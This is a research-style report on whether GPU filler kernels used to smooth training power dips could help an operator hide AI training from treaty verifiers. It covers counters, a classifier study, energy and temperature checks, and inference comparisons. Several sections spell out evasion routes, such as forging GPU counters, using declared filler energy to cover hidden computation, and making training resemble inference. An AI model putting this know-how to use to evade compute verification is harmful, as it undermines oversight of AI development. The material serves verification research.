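| Activity counters | Compute units, tensor cores, memory and links, averaged over an interval | Low, but reading them takes administrator rights |
| Developer profilers | Detailed counts for each kernel | Programs can run more than ten times slower |

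NVIDIA's *Profiling* defines the activity counters. Compute-unit activity is the share of time in which a streaming multiprocessor has at least one active warp (a group of 32 threads), averaged over all multiprocessors. A warp waiting for data counts as active, so this counter can be high while the GPU does little computing. Occupancy is the number of warps present as a fraction of the maximum. Tensor activity is the share of cycles in which the tensor cores' pipeline is busy. Memory activity is the share of cycles in which data moves to or from the GPU's main memory, and in practice it peaks at around 80%. Link traffic is measured in bytes per second.

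A newer interface adds separate values for each type of tensor instruction, a count of context switches, and running totals since the last reboot, according to NVIDIA's *GPM Enums*. It works only on the H100's generation and later, according to NVIDIA's *GPM Functions*.

Neither interface shows which kernel caused a reading. For that, NVIDIA refers developers to profilers such as Nsight Compute. The profilers and the monitoring software use the same counting hardware, so an administrator has to pause monitoring before using a profiler. The activity readings are blank during the pause.

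### What a filled stall should look like

The closest published measurement to a register-only filler is an example in NVIDIA's documentation. A test program multiplied half-precision matrices on an A100's tensor cores for ten seconds. The GPU's engine was active about 97% of the time, tensor activity was about 93%, and memory activity was 0.000. A program can therefore keep the tensor cores almost fully busy without touching main memory. Training cannot do this for long, because it has to fetch parameters and intermediate results from there.

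A real communication stall also contains the gradient exchange, which does use memory. In Meta's cluster, Ardestani and colleagues give each GPU 100 GB per second of network bandwidth to other servers. If the memory handles each exchanged byte up to four times, to read it, add it and write it back, the traffic comes to 400 GB per second. The memory of a GB200 GPU can move about 8,000 GB per second, so the exchange would use roughly 5% of it. The following pattern should result:

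| Reading | Training computes | Unfilled stall | Stall with Meta's smoother | Stall with Firefly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor activity | High | Near zero | High | High |
| Memory activity | Moderate to high | A few per cent | A few per cent | Slightly higher, if Firefly's matrices come from memory |
| Link traffic | Varies | High | High | High |
| Extra processes | None | None | None described | Firefly and an MPS server |

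Filler should stand out because memory is almost idle while the tensor cores and links are busy. Busy cores and links are not suspicious on their own, since training often exchanges some gradients while computing others, and inference on a model that spans several GPUs also sends data between them.

Meta's smoother keeps a fixed number of warps on every streaming multiprocessor, which should leave a second sign in the counters. Compute-unit activity should stay near 100% throughout the stall, and occupancy should stay low if the number of warps is small. The A100 in NVIDIA's example allows 2,048 threads per multiprocessor, or 64 warps, so a filler with four warps would show an occupancy of about 6%. Ardestani and colleagues do not say how many warps they use.

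Tensor activity is a more reliable sign than overall utilisation that filler has replaced idle time. Utilisation records whether any program was active, and communication libraries run small kernels of their own, so it can stay high during a stall even without filler.

The traffic counter to watch depends on the server. Within a server or rack, GPUs exchange gradients over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. Gradients bound for other racks leave through network cards. In Meta's design those cards are attached to the CPU, so this traffic should appear on the link between the GPU and the CPU. NVIDIA lists separate counters for that link.

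All of this requires readings short enough to fit inside a stall. At the shortest sampling interval, 100 ms, a 300 ms stall contains at least two complete readings. A 133 ms stall, the shortest in the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, contains a complete reading only a third of the time. Some GPUs also cannot collect every activity counter at once, so the software rotates through them, and NVIDIA warns that this produces zeros at high sampling rates. A verifier could mistake such a zero for idle memory during a filled stall.

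Firefly needs its own process and an MPS server, and both should appear in the list of running processes. If an operator ran a separate filler process without MPS, the GPU would have to switch between contexts, and the newer interface counts those switches. Meta's smoother may add neither extra processes nor context switches, since it seems to load with the training software. An MPS server is weak evidence of filler, because operators also use MPS to fit several small inference jobs on one GPU.

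### Separating filler from training

The counters add the filler's activity to that of training, so Firefly has to pause to check whether training has resumed. A verifier also has trouble telling the two apart but cannot make the filler pause.

Suppose an iteration lasts one second, with 700 ms of computation and a 300 ms stall. Tensor activity is 60% during computation, and the filler raises it from zero to 90% during the stall. The average over the iteration rises from 42% to 69%. A one-second average of 69% could also come from a job that has no stalls and runs at 69% tensor activity throughout. If the verifier used tensor activity to estimate how much computing went into training, the filler would inflate the estimate by almost two-thirds.

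Memory activity could help separate training's share of tensor activity from the filler's. A filler that uses only registers adds no memory activity, so the memory counter depends on training alone. If memory activity in the example is 40% during computation and 4% during the stall, it averages 29% with or without filler. A verifier who knew that this job, without filler, has 1.5 times as much tensor activity as memory activity would attribute about 44 percentage points of tensor activity to training and 25 to filler, close to the true 42 and 27.

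The method depends on knowing that ratio, which changes with the model and the software. If the verifier assumed 1.8 instead of 1.5, the filler estimate would fall from 25% to 16%. An operator who wanted to understate a training run could claim a high share of filler, and the verifier could not disprove the claim from the counters alone.

The ratio is also weak evidence of whether the remaining work is training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 286 non-training configurations, mostly inference, on an H100. In 101 of them, the number of operations per byte of memory traffic fell within the range of training. Reading a long prompt, the first step in answering a request, came very close to training on this measure.

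Counter totals since the last reboot have no sampling gaps, so a verifier who reads them at the start and end of a month gets the average tensor activity and link traffic for the whole period. A total of elapsed cycles would help reveal a reboot between the two readings. But a monthly average mixes computation, stalls and filler even more than a one-second reading does.

The GB200's lifetime counter records wear from the GPU's built-in power smoothing. If Oracle's estimate that this lifetime lasts one to two years is right, a GPU in heavy use would lose about 4 to 8 percentage points of remaining life each month. A verifier who checked monthly could therefore see whether the GPU had relied on smoothing.

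Heavy wear on the GPU's built-in power-smoothing feature would be consistent with weeks of synchronous training but would not prove it, since any load with frequent dips could engage the feature. Light wear is even less conclusive, because a software filler keeps the GPU active and leaves the feature little to do, so the counter should barely move. Energy storage in the racks could have the same effect if the operator leaves the power floor low.

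### A classifier that uses the cheap readings

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a program can recognise training from basic GPU readings when the operator tries to make them misleading. Rahman works at MIRI, whose draft treaty would need such a test. The program reads nine values every second: GPU utilisation, memory utilisation, memory in use, power, temperature, the clock speeds of the compute units and the memory, and traffic to and from the CPU. It does not use tensor activity or NVLink traffic.

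The dataset contains 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models from four generations, including consumer cards. It covers 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 inference workloads and 19 workloads unrelated to AI, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. A table in the paper lists 16 in the last group. The runs were short, averaging five GPU-minutes each.

The program splits the readings into windows, usually 30 seconds long, and calculates 166 features for each. These include averages and ranges, how power and memory use vary together, and whether power use follows a repeating pattern. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, then classifies each window as training or not.

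In each of five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari designed new disguises against the current classifier and then retrained it on them. The 20 families of disguise included changing how busy the GPU appeared, mixing training with other work, and spreading training over several GPUs.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All workloads together, with the test runs kept out of training | 98.2% of windows classified correctly |
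| Each of 18 disguise families held out in turn | 95.2% detected on average |
| The same, including two families by an evader who knew the classifier's internals | 92.2% detected on average |
| The hardest family | 42.6% detected |
| The four families that used several GPUs | 99.6–100% detected |
| Disguises that the classifier had already seen | 100% detected |

The held-out tests are a better guide than the paper's headline figure of 98.2% to how well the classifier would detect a disguise new to the verifier. They also show how much training on other disguises improved detection. A version trained only on undisguised work detected 0% of one family of disguises, 6% of a second and 11% of a third. In the hardest family, the evader knew the classifier's internals and mixed other work with fine-tuning that changes few of a model's parameters. This shows that detection can fail, although such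 fine-tuning is far from the large-scale training that most proposed agreements would restrict.

The classifier also raised false alarms, labelling 3.1% of the windows without training as training in the pooled test. If that rate held in a building with 50,000 GPUs running only inference, the classifier would flag about 1,500 of them at any moment, so a verifier would have to combine results from many windows and GPUs before acting. The rate might be higher in practice, because Rahman and Tajdari did not test inference services that handle many users at once, which is how companies run most large models.

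None of the 20 families, as Rahman and Tajdari describe them, fills communication waits with dummy computation. Some do add computation, but by alternating training with other programs, and one adds idle time. Rahman and Tajdari wrote all the disguises in PyTorch and did not test custom kernels, so nothing they tested resembled Meta's smoother, which works at the level of individual tensor instructions. Their largest machines had eight GPUs in one server, where gradients travel over fast links, so the long stalls that filler is meant to cover in a large cluster probably never occurred.

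Filler could weaken some of the features the classifier relies on. In the version Rahman and Tajdari propose to deploy, a second stage separates training from inference by the shape and rhythm of the readings and ignores their absolute level. Filler flattens the power reading and probably weakens its correlation with memory use, a feature they added to catch difficult disguises. But register-only filler leaves memory utilisation and traffic to the CPU unchanged, so the rhythm of those readings should not change. Sampling once per second captures only rhythms slower than 0.5 Hz, which suggests that the classifier did not depend much on dips at 1 Hz even without filler.

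This study doesn't show whether filler would lower the detection rate. That may matter less if the classifier is retrained, because it detected every disguise once it had been trained on examples. An operator who runs filler openly to protect the grid could supply examples of filler.

Rahman and Tajdari contrast their method with WAVE (Xu and colleagues, 2026), which uses the Nsight Compute profiler. WAVE reads 24 counters for each kernel and identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy. The profiling makes a workload take 13 to 54 times as long to run (an overhead of 1,200–5,300%). The two methods' accuracy figures are not comparable, because WAVE distinguishes types of inference, while Rahman and Tajdari separate training from everything else.

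Unlike the low-overhead readings, a profiler that reports on each kernel could in principle list a filler separately. But profiling slows a GPU, and in synchronous training one slow GPU holds back all the others, so the verifier could not profile even a small sample of GPUs without slowing the whole job. The slowdown would also change the timing of the stalls that the filler responds to. A profiler might be practical for a short inspection of a declared filler, but not for continuous monitoring.

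### Can a verifier trust the readings?

Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) write in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that anyone with privileged access to the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's counters. Even the H100 has no built-in tamper-proof log. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compares three ways to measure computation on the chip and considers adapting today's counters the cheapest but also the weakest against a determined opponent, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging.

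How much this matters depends on who is hiding the training. If the suspect is a cloud customer, the provider can read the counters itself, as long as the customer controls only its own programs and not the host's operating system, as Rahman and Tajdari assume. But Choukse and colleagues report that at large providers, the customer's virtual machine usually has direct access to the GPU. The driver that answers the queries then normally runs inside that machine, so the provider would need a separate path to the GPU that bypasses the customer's software.

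If a verifier suspects the operator, someone else has to confirm the operator's readings. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* describes an agent that collects GPU telemetry from machines enrolled in the company's Fleet Intelligence service. A service like this could give the verifier another source, but the agent runs on the operator's machines, so an operator with full control could still feed it false values.

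### Attested telemetry

One reply is to make the chip vouch for its own readings. Rahman and Tajdari say that their results hold for an untrusted operator only if the hardware provides three protections:

- The monitoring program has to read the counters through a path that the operator cannot alter.
- The chip has to sign the readings with a key built into the hardware, and include a fresh random value so that the operator cannot replay old ones.
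- The machine has to prove that it is running the approved monitoring program and not a modified copy.

No current GPU offers all of this. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode protects a customer's work from the host, but Monfared and colleagues point out that NVIDIA does not intend it to withstand advanced physical attacks, and that researchers have broken it at low cost. An operator that has a chip in its own building for years is well placed to try such attacks. Ansari cites an estimate that full on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to become widespread enough.

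Ansari argues that the standard should be evidence of tampering, as in nuclear inspections, rather than unbreakable hardware. A verifier who detects tampering can demand an explanation. But even genuine readings would combine the filler and the training job in one total. To separate them, the chip would also have to attest which programs were running, or its designers would have to add counters for each process.

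### Checks that bypass the counters

Monfared and colleagues look for a signal of GPU use that is still available when neither the host nor the GPU can be trusted. The verifier sends the GPU a randomly generated task, such as a matrix multiplication with a known number of operations, and times how long the result takes to return. It repeats this many times and compares the average with a limit. A GPU busy with other work should take longer. The researchers present the results as indicators of use, not proof.

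Firefly and Meta's smoother both yield to other work, so a task that arrives during a filled stall should displace the filler and finish quickly. A task that arrives during computation would have to compete with training. A GPU that shows constant high activity but finishes some tasks almost as fast as an idle one is therefore probably running work that yields. Testing for this can slow training, because each test task can delay one GPU and therefore the whole synchronous job.

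A power meter offers another check. Rahman and Tajdari put a smart plug on a desktop computer with an RTX 5080 and recorded 49 workloads, pairing 13,571 readings from the plug with the GPU's own. For the 13 ordinary workloads, including an idle machine, the power at the wall was close to

*P*(wall) = 0.97 × *P*(GPU) + 76 W

The 76 W covers the rest of the computer. A forged GPU power reading would have to fit this relationship, or it could be detected with the plug meter. The plug meter also showed a change that the GPU's readings missed. Several disguises made the CPU work hard, which raised the power used outside the GPU from the usual 68–80 W to 180–230 W. Firefly's monitoring program also occupies many CPU cores, so it might cause a similar increase.

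The verifier would first need to know how much honestly reported readings can differ. The fit above, which comes from a single desktop computer, has a typical error of 38 W. Ardestani and colleagues found that the power supplies in Meta's racks consistently report more power than an oscilloscope measures. Kimpson and colleagues note that NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the A100's on-chip energy counter. A mismatch of a few per cent could therefore be a calibration error.

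A verifier could check the power reading with a meter and link traffic at a switch or cable, but tensor and memory activity stay inside the chip. An operator could forge the counters to show a different mix of tensor and memory activity and still match the meter, because many mixes draw the same power.

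## What do temperature and energy totals reveal?

A filler kernel can hide the dips in a training job's power draw, but it always increases the job's total electricity use, which a verifier can measure with its own meter.

### How much energy filler adds

Call the power that training draws while it computes 1. Let *ρ* be the share of each iteration that the job spends computing, *l* the power level during the stall without filler, and *f* the level with filler. The average power is then *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*l* without filler and *ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*f* with it. Dividing the difference by the unfilled average gives the overhead:

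overhead = (1 − *ρ*)(*f* − *l*) / (*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*l*)

Suppose computation takes 70% of the iteration and the filler restores full power, so *f* = 1. If the GPU's power falls only to 70% during the stall, the average dip that Ko and Zhu assume, the overhead is 0.09 / 0.91, or 9.9%. If it falls to 30%, the overhead is 0.21 / 0.79, or 26.6%. The length of the stall matters as much as its depth:

| Share of the iteration spent computing | Overhead if power falls to 70% | Overhead if power falls to 30% |
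|---|---|---|
| 55% | 15.6% | 46.0% |
| 70% | 9.9% | 26.6% |
| 80% | 6.4% | 16.3% |

Choukse and colleagues found 10.5% in simulation, which falls within this range, but their floor was 90% of TDP, so *f* was about 0.9. With computation at 70% of the iteration, the formula gives 10.5% if power falls to about 59% during the stall. It gives the same result if power falls to 20% for 13% of the time. Choukse and colleagues don't state how deep or long the dips in their trace were, but they note that communication power can be close to idle, which suggests deep and fairly short dips.

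The formula compares equal periods of time, so it leaves out the extra energy a run uses if the filler slows training. In the 9.9% case, a 3% slowdown would raise the overhead for the whole run to 13.2%, and a 5% slowdown would raise it to 15.4%.

The percentages are smaller at a rack's meter because the rest of the rack draws power all the time. If GPUs account for 70% of the rack's peak power and the rest stays constant, the 9.9% becomes 6.7% and the 26.6% becomes 17%.

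### What a monthly total can show

With perfect filler, the job on 50,000 GPUs that draw 700 W each while computing uses 35 MW continuously, or 25.2 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in a 30-day month. Without filler it would use 22.9 GWh if the dips are shallow (to 70% of computing power) and 19.9 GWh if they are deep (to 30%).

A verifier who reads 25 GWh on the meter learns that the chips ran close to full power for almost the whole month. Training with filler kernels would produce that total, but so would an inference service with a constant queue of work, or training without filler that overlaps communication with computation well enough to run with little stalling. Kimpson and colleagues tested their detector on a simulated inference service that averages only half of peak power, which would come to about 12.6 GWh here. But they chose that level, and a real service's average depends on how busy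 it is.

The total is therefore useful only when the verifier can compare it with a declared workload. An operator might declare how many requests the site served and with which model. The verifier could run a sample of those requests on its own hardware, measure the energy and scale it up. A total far above this estimate would need an explanation.

Even an honest declaration won't match exactly. Kimpson and colleagues cite a finding from Meta's Llama 3 team that temperature changes shift training throughput by 1–2% over a day. Cooling makes a bigger difference if the meter covers the whole building. *Literature Study on Operational Data Analytics Frameworks in Large-scale Computing Infrastructures* (2026) reports that the building housing Summit, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in the United States, used 1.11 times as much power as the computing equipment on average, but 1.22 times as much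 in summer, when it needed chilled water. That 10% change from the weather is as large as the overhead of filler in the shallow case. A meter on the supply to the computing equipment would avoid most of this problem.

Low energy totals are more informative than high ones because they limit how long the site could have run at high power. If the 50,000 GPUs never draw less than 7 MW and use 10.8 GWh in a 30-day month, their average draw is 15 MW. The site could then have run at 35 MW for at most (15 − 7) / (35 − 7), or 29%, of the month, which is just under nine days.

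That many GPUs can still do a lot of computation in nine days. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, by Kimpson and colleagues, reports that an A100 used 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation when multiplying matrices of 16-bit numbers. MIRI's draft treaty would ban training runs at 10^24 operations, which would take 0.3 to 0.6 GWh at that rate. A real run would use more because it also has to move data, while newer chips use less energy per operation. Either way, a run at the limit would use a few per cent of the site's monthly energy, which is less than the uncertainty about filler.

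### Temperature follows power slowly

Nearly all the electricity that a GPU draws turns into heat, so its temperature is a delayed and smoothed copy of its power. *ETCInfer* (2026), which presents a scheduler that takes heat into account, models a GPU this way, with about 80–85% of the power going into the chip itself and most of the rest into its memory. In the simplest version, the GPU has a heat capacity *C* and loses heat to coolant at temperature *T*c through a thermal resistance *R*:

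*C* × d*T*/d*t* = *P* − (*T* − *T*c) / *R*

At constant power the temperature settles at *T*c + *RP*. After a change in power, it covers 63% of the way to its new value in the time τ = *RC*. If the power rises and falls at a frequency *F*, the temperature wave is smaller than a very slow change in power would produce, by the factor

1 / √(1 + (2π*F*τ)²)

When iterations repeat once a second, a part with a τ of 1 second keeps 16% of the wave's amplitude, compared with 3% for a τ of 5 seconds and 0.3% for a τ of a minute.

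A real GPU contains parts of all these kinds. Lu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *HeatCache*, model a liquid-cooled GPU as a chain of four heat stores: the chip, its package, the coolant and the radiator. The chip reacts fastest. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes thermal transients in AI hardware that rise in under a millisecond. The chip as a whole takes longer to change temperature. In tests for *Kareus* (2026), which tunes training to use less energy, a five-second pause reliably brought the GPU below 32 °C, though the time needed depends on the server's cooling. A training rhythm near 1 Hz should therefore be visible in the temperature of the hottest points on the chip, weaker in the average chip temperature and absent from the coolant temperature.

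Google's measurements on its TPUs are the closest published evidence of how smoothing affects this cycle. Gan and Ranganathan describe compiler-based balancing that cut the swings in power and hotspot temperature by about half each, as the simple model predicts. If the two swings keep shrinking in proportion, a filler that restored full power immediately should remove nearly all of the thermal cycle.

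Nobody appears to have published a temperature trace of a GPU running a filler kernel. The Microsoft, Meta and Oracle teams report power and slowdown but not temperature. Operators can collect such data. *Revealing power, energy and thermal dynamics of a 200PF pre-exascale supercomputer* analyses more than 100 readings per second from each of Summit's 4,626 nodes throughout 2020, but those jobs ran years before Firefly.

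Filler makes the hardware's temperature steadier but higher. Gan and Ranganathan write that Google already keeps the maximum temperature well under control. They worry about repeated temperature swings, which can warp parts, degrade the material that carries heat away from the chip, and contribute to electromigration, the gradual movement of metal in the chip's wiring. According to the literature study, the Summit team also suspected that temperature changes affect GPU failures more than the temperature level does, though their results for cooler GPUs were inconclusive.

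### Reading filler from a thermometer

A verifier would struggle to recognise the rise in average temperature. If a GPU runs 20 °C above its coolant without filler, the overheads of 9.9% and 26.6% would add about 2 °C and 5 °C. GPUs doing identical work differ by more than that. In *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal* (2022), temperatures ranged from 40 to 62 °C across Summit's water-cooled GPUs running the same matrix multiplication. *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) reports that paired GPUs in the same package differed by 5–10 °C and that GPUs at the back of a server stayed hotter than those at the front throughout training.

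The cooling system and the clock speed also affect a GPU's temperature. In *Cooling Matters*, a comparison of liquid-cooled and air-cooled H100 servers, the liquid-cooled GPUs stayed between 41 and 50 °C under AI workloads. The model in *Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) predicts that a GPU's steady temperature rises with both its clock speed and its workload. A verifier would therefore have to compare each GPU with its own past readings at the same coolant temperature and clock speed. Even then, a steady and slightly higher temperature might only reflect a heavier workload.

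Temperature is more useful as a second energy meter. The heat that coolant carries away equals its flow rate times its heat capacity times its rise in temperature. *A GPU Spatial Processing System for CHIME* (2020), which describes the liquid-cooled GPU racks of a Canadian radio telescope, found that a different temperature gap, between the two coolant loops on either side of a rack's heat exchanger, varied linearly with the rack's power. With a flow meter and two thermometers on a cooling loop, a verifier could check the electrical total without touching the power supply, and batteries in the rack would hardly affect the result over a month. But filler and training heat the coolant the same way, so this method can only confirm the total.

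### Could declared filler pay for hidden computation?

An operator who declares filler can use it to explain energy that may have gone to something else. In the example above, filler uses 2.3 GWh a month if the dips are shallow. At the A100's measured energy use for 16-bit matrix multiplication, that would be enough for about 4 to 7 × 10^24 operations, several times MIRI's limit.

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* does not discuss filler, but it gives a method for estimating how much computation such an explanation could hide. Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier has a meter the operator can't forge and that the declared work really ran, which the verifier has to confirm by other means. The operator controls everything else. The energy over a period is then

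*E* = *r*d × *C*d + *r*h × *C*h + *E*₀

Here *C*d and *C*h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, *r*d and *r*h are the average energy each kind uses per operation, and *E*₀ is the overhead energy that the machine uses without computing. The verifier sees only *E*. Under these assumptions, the shape of the power trace adds no information about the amount of computation, because the energy per operation can change from moment to moment.

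The energy used per operation varies widely. On the A100, it changed by a factor of 13.5 depending on the number format, and by a factor of 1.9 depending on the values multiplied, since multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. Where the data sat in the chip's memory changed it by only 4%. The verifier has to accept any total up to the most energy the declared work could honestly have used. If the operator runs that work with less energy, it can use the difference for hidden operations.

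Hidden work also needs free time on the chip. Let *h* be the declared work as a share of the machine's full capacity, *K* the machine's peak speed in the declared format, Δ*P*₀ the uncertainty in its overhead power, and γ the speed of the hidden format relative to the declared one. The most work the operator could hide, as a share of the machine's capacity, is the smaller of an energy limit and a time limit:

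β = min [ *h* × (*r*max − *r*min) / *r*h + Δ*P*₀ / (*r*h × *K*), (1 − *h*) × γ ]

If the declared work uses 16-bit numbers, the energies *r*min and *r*max are the 1.10 and 2.19 pJ given above. The hidden operation that uses the least energy, multiplying zeros in an 8-bit format, takes 0.51 pJ and runs twice as fast. The overhead is uncertain by about 41 W, because an idle card draws more power just after heavy work than when it is cold. The worst case occurs when the declared work fills 42% of capacity, where the energy limit (0.90 + 0.26) and the time limit (0.58 × 2) both equal 1.16.

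The meter therefore can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the whole machine could do in the declared format. This bound combines the extremes of several measurements that might not occur together, so Kimpson and colleagues also tested two ten-second runs with the same declared work. One also contained hidden 8-bit operations, and the runs were matched to use nearly the same energy. The largest hidden load that passed was 41% of the machine's capacity, so the true worst case is between 41% and 116%.

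If the verifier knows more, the bound shrinks:

| What the verifier also knows or assumes | Upper bound β |
|---|---|
| Only the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as realistic 8-bit transformer layers | 0.071 |
| The GPU stayed warm and loaded throughout | 0.059 |

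Each row also assumes the conditions in the rows above it. The second row depends on knowing the clock speed and where the data is stored, and no verifier can currently observe either from outside. Without that information, re-running the work leaves β at about 1. The third row depends on two transformer configurations whose lowest-energy operation used 2.53 pJ, and other useful work might use less. All the figures come from one GPU model and its on-chip energy counter. Kimpson and colleagues offer no version for a whole facility, where the operator could also choose how to spread work across chips.

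A verifier who accepts a filler declaration without checking it has to add the filler's energy to the energy limit. The increase is

(1 − *ρ*)(*f* − *l*) × *P* / (*r*h × *K*)

where *P* is the GPU's power while computing. A busy A100 draws about 370 W. With computation at 70% of the iteration and perfect filler, the filler uses 33 W on average if the dips are shallow and 78 W if they are deep. At 2.53 pJ per operation, that energy would pay for hidden work equal to 4% or 10% of the machine's capacity. On the table's most favourable conditions, declared filler would therefore nearly double or triple the amount of work the operator could hide.

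Re-running the declared work closes this gap less easily for filler than for training, because a training job leaves checkpoints that a verifier can reproduce, while a filler discards its results. The operator could keep a checksum of those results, but this would require extra memory traffic or computing time.

Using the energy for hidden work would also be harder than the arithmetic suggests, because a hidden job in the gaps would face the same reloading and memory overheads that led Choukse and colleagues to choose dummy work for Firefly. An operator who stored the energy in rack batteries could not pass off hidden work as filler, because there would be no filler to declare.

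## Can filler make training look like inference?

An operator who trains a model at a site declared for inference needs filler to hide the rhythm of training and make the remaining load resemble an inference service. A flat power trace doesn't guarantee that resemblance, because many kinds of work draw steady power. Filler may also fail to hide the rhythm. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a line tracker on the facility's meter detected every training run that used filler, though a fast filler in a real cluster might leave too little rhythm to detect.

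### What an inference service looks like

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and answers a request in two phases. In prefill, the GPU reads the whole prompt at once and stores intermediate results in memory, in the key-value cache. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and for each token it reads the model's parameters and the cache again. According to *The Cost of Context* (2026), prefill keeps the GPU's arithmetic units fully busy, while in decode the GPU spends most of its time loading data.

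Prefill therefore draws more power than decode. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) gives ranges of 80–90% of TDP for prefill and 40–60% for decode, based on earlier measurements.

Decode also repeats a step, but much faster than training does. Meta's Llama-3 70B model has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 GB as 16-bit numbers. If four H100s share the model, each reads 35 GB per step, which takes at least 10 milliseconds at about 3,350 GB per second. The steps can therefore repeat up to 100 times per second, far above the 0.3–1.7 Hz range where the line tracker searches for training.

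Because servers admit new requests at every step, prefill for one user overlaps with decode for others. Wilkins and colleagues ran seven language models on servers with eight A100s or H100s and measured power four times per second. Power jumped when a request arrived, stayed level while the server generated answers, and dropped as requests finished. They trained a model to reproduce these traces from only the number of active requests and the latest change in that number. Its estimate of total energy was within 5% for most of the conventional language models. The error was about 11% for two mixture-of-experts models because their power also depended on which sub-networks each token passed through.

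Power looks steadier on a busy server. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured power ten times per second on servers with four H100s at the National Laboratory of the Rockies in the United States. When they gave Llama-3 70B a batch of prompts all at once, power rose with the number of prompts up to about 325, then levelled off near 2.8 kW, compared with a combined GPU and CPU rating of 3.52 kW per server. The two CPUs together draw about 130 W when idle, so the GPUs could have been running at up to 95% of TDP. That is far above the usual range for decode, probably because each read of the parameters in a large batch serves many requests and so requires more arithmetic.

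They also sent requests at a constant rate for three minutes, as a live service might receive them. Power again levelled off near 2.8 kW, at 25 requests per second, but it sometimes dropped suddenly. Wilkins and colleagues also saw dips at high load, when the queue of requests briefly ran empty.

Power dips on different inference servers don't coincide, because the servers don't wait for each other at a shared step. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a hall of 240 servers using a day of request records from Microsoft. The standard deviation of the power divided by its average fell from 0.583 for a single server to 0.127 for the site. If the servers were fully independent, it would have fallen to 0.583 / √240, or about 0.04. Most of the difference probably comes from the daily rise and fall in demand, which all servers share. The site drew 0.63 MW on average and never changed by more than 0.11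 MW in 15 minutes, whereas the power of a synchronous training job can drop by most of its value almost instantly. Wilkins and colleagues warn that more of the variation would remain if requests to different servers rose and fell together.

Over hours and days, an inference site's power use follows user demand. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year at a 1 MW site, also using Microsoft's request patterns. Power rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower on weekends. *Workload composition smooths aggregate power demand while sustaining short-horizon ramps* (2026) finds the same daily pattern across a range of simulated inference systems. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) also attributes variation to events and product releases, and contrasts these causes with the "synchronized software barriers" of training.

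### Filled training beside inference

| Feature | Inference for live users | Training with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Power of one server | Rises and falls as requests come and go, steadier under heavy load | Steady, apart from what the filler misses |
| Power of the whole site | Follows a daily and weekly curve | Flat for weeks, apart from faults and restarts |
| Memory activity | High during decode, while the tensor cores wait | Low during each filled stall, while the tensor cores are busy |
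| Traffic between servers | Usually small, and irregular | A large exchange in every iteration |
| Response to requests | Power follows them | None |

Power level doesn't distinguish training with filler from inference. Meta's smoother holds a GPU at a little over three-quarters of its power limit, and Firefly can reach 100% of TDP. A saturated inference server also comes close to TDP.

A flat power trace over several days is stronger evidence of training, because a live service that runs this steadily is likely to answer some requests too slowly. In the simulation by Vercellino and colleagues, peak power was about twice the average when the servers were in use 40% of the time, and only 1.21 times the average when they were in use 80% of the time. But at 80%, the site could not handle about 15% of requests within the researchers' ten-second limit on response time, so they expect inference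 operators to accept lower utilisation. A flat trace near full power is therefore a reason to question an operator's claim to be running a live chat service.

Batch inference can easily explain a steady power draw near the maximum, and saturated batch jobs are the form of inference whose power draw is most like that of training with filler. A company that summarises millions of stored documents, for example, always has work queued and no users waiting for quick answers, so its GPUs can run near full power day and night. Live services may also run batch jobs during quiet hours.

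Changes in how models are served are also making inference power steadier. Serving software often cuts long prompts into chunks and mixes them with decode, so that one long prompt doesn't delay other users' answers. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) measured a GPU's power and found that chunking made it rise and fall much more slowly but left the peak unchanged. Some operators instead run prefill and decode on separate groups of GPUs, as *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* describes. A prefill group with a constant supply of prompts should draw high, steady power and do mostly arithmetic, as training with filler does.

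Judged by memory activity, however, filler makes a stall look less like decode than an empty stall would. Decode keeps the memory busy and leaves the tensor cores waiting, while a filler that multiplies numbers in registers keeps the tensor cores busy and leaves the memory idle. The verifier can see this difference only in the GPU's own counters, which an operator with full control of the machine could forge.

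Filler doesn't change network traffic, so the traffic is harder to disguise as inference. An inference request and its answer are a few kilobytes of text. If a model fits on one server, as in the tests by Vercellino and colleagues, the servers send each other almost nothing else. In Meta's training cluster, by contrast, each GPU can exchange 100 GB per second with other servers, so it could transfer up to 30 GB during a 300 ms stall in every iteration.

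Inference across several servers narrows this gap but does not close it. When prefill and decode run on separate servers, the prefill servers must send the cache to the decode servers. For Llama-3 70B the cache takes about a third of a megabyte per token, so 25 prompts per second of 1,000 tokens each would produce roughly 8 GB per second. Four GPUs with Meta's network connections could exchange 400 GB per second. The cache also flows only one way, whereas in an all-reduce every GPU both sends and receives. Very large models that span many servers exchange more data, but in decode they do so many times per second, without pauses of hundreds of milliseconds between exchanges. A verifier who measured traffic at the network switches would probably recognise filled training more easily from that traffic than from power. Ansari cites classifiers that used power and network bandwidth, among other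 readings, to identify AI training with 95% accuracy, but notes that nobody had systematically tested them against deliberate evasion.

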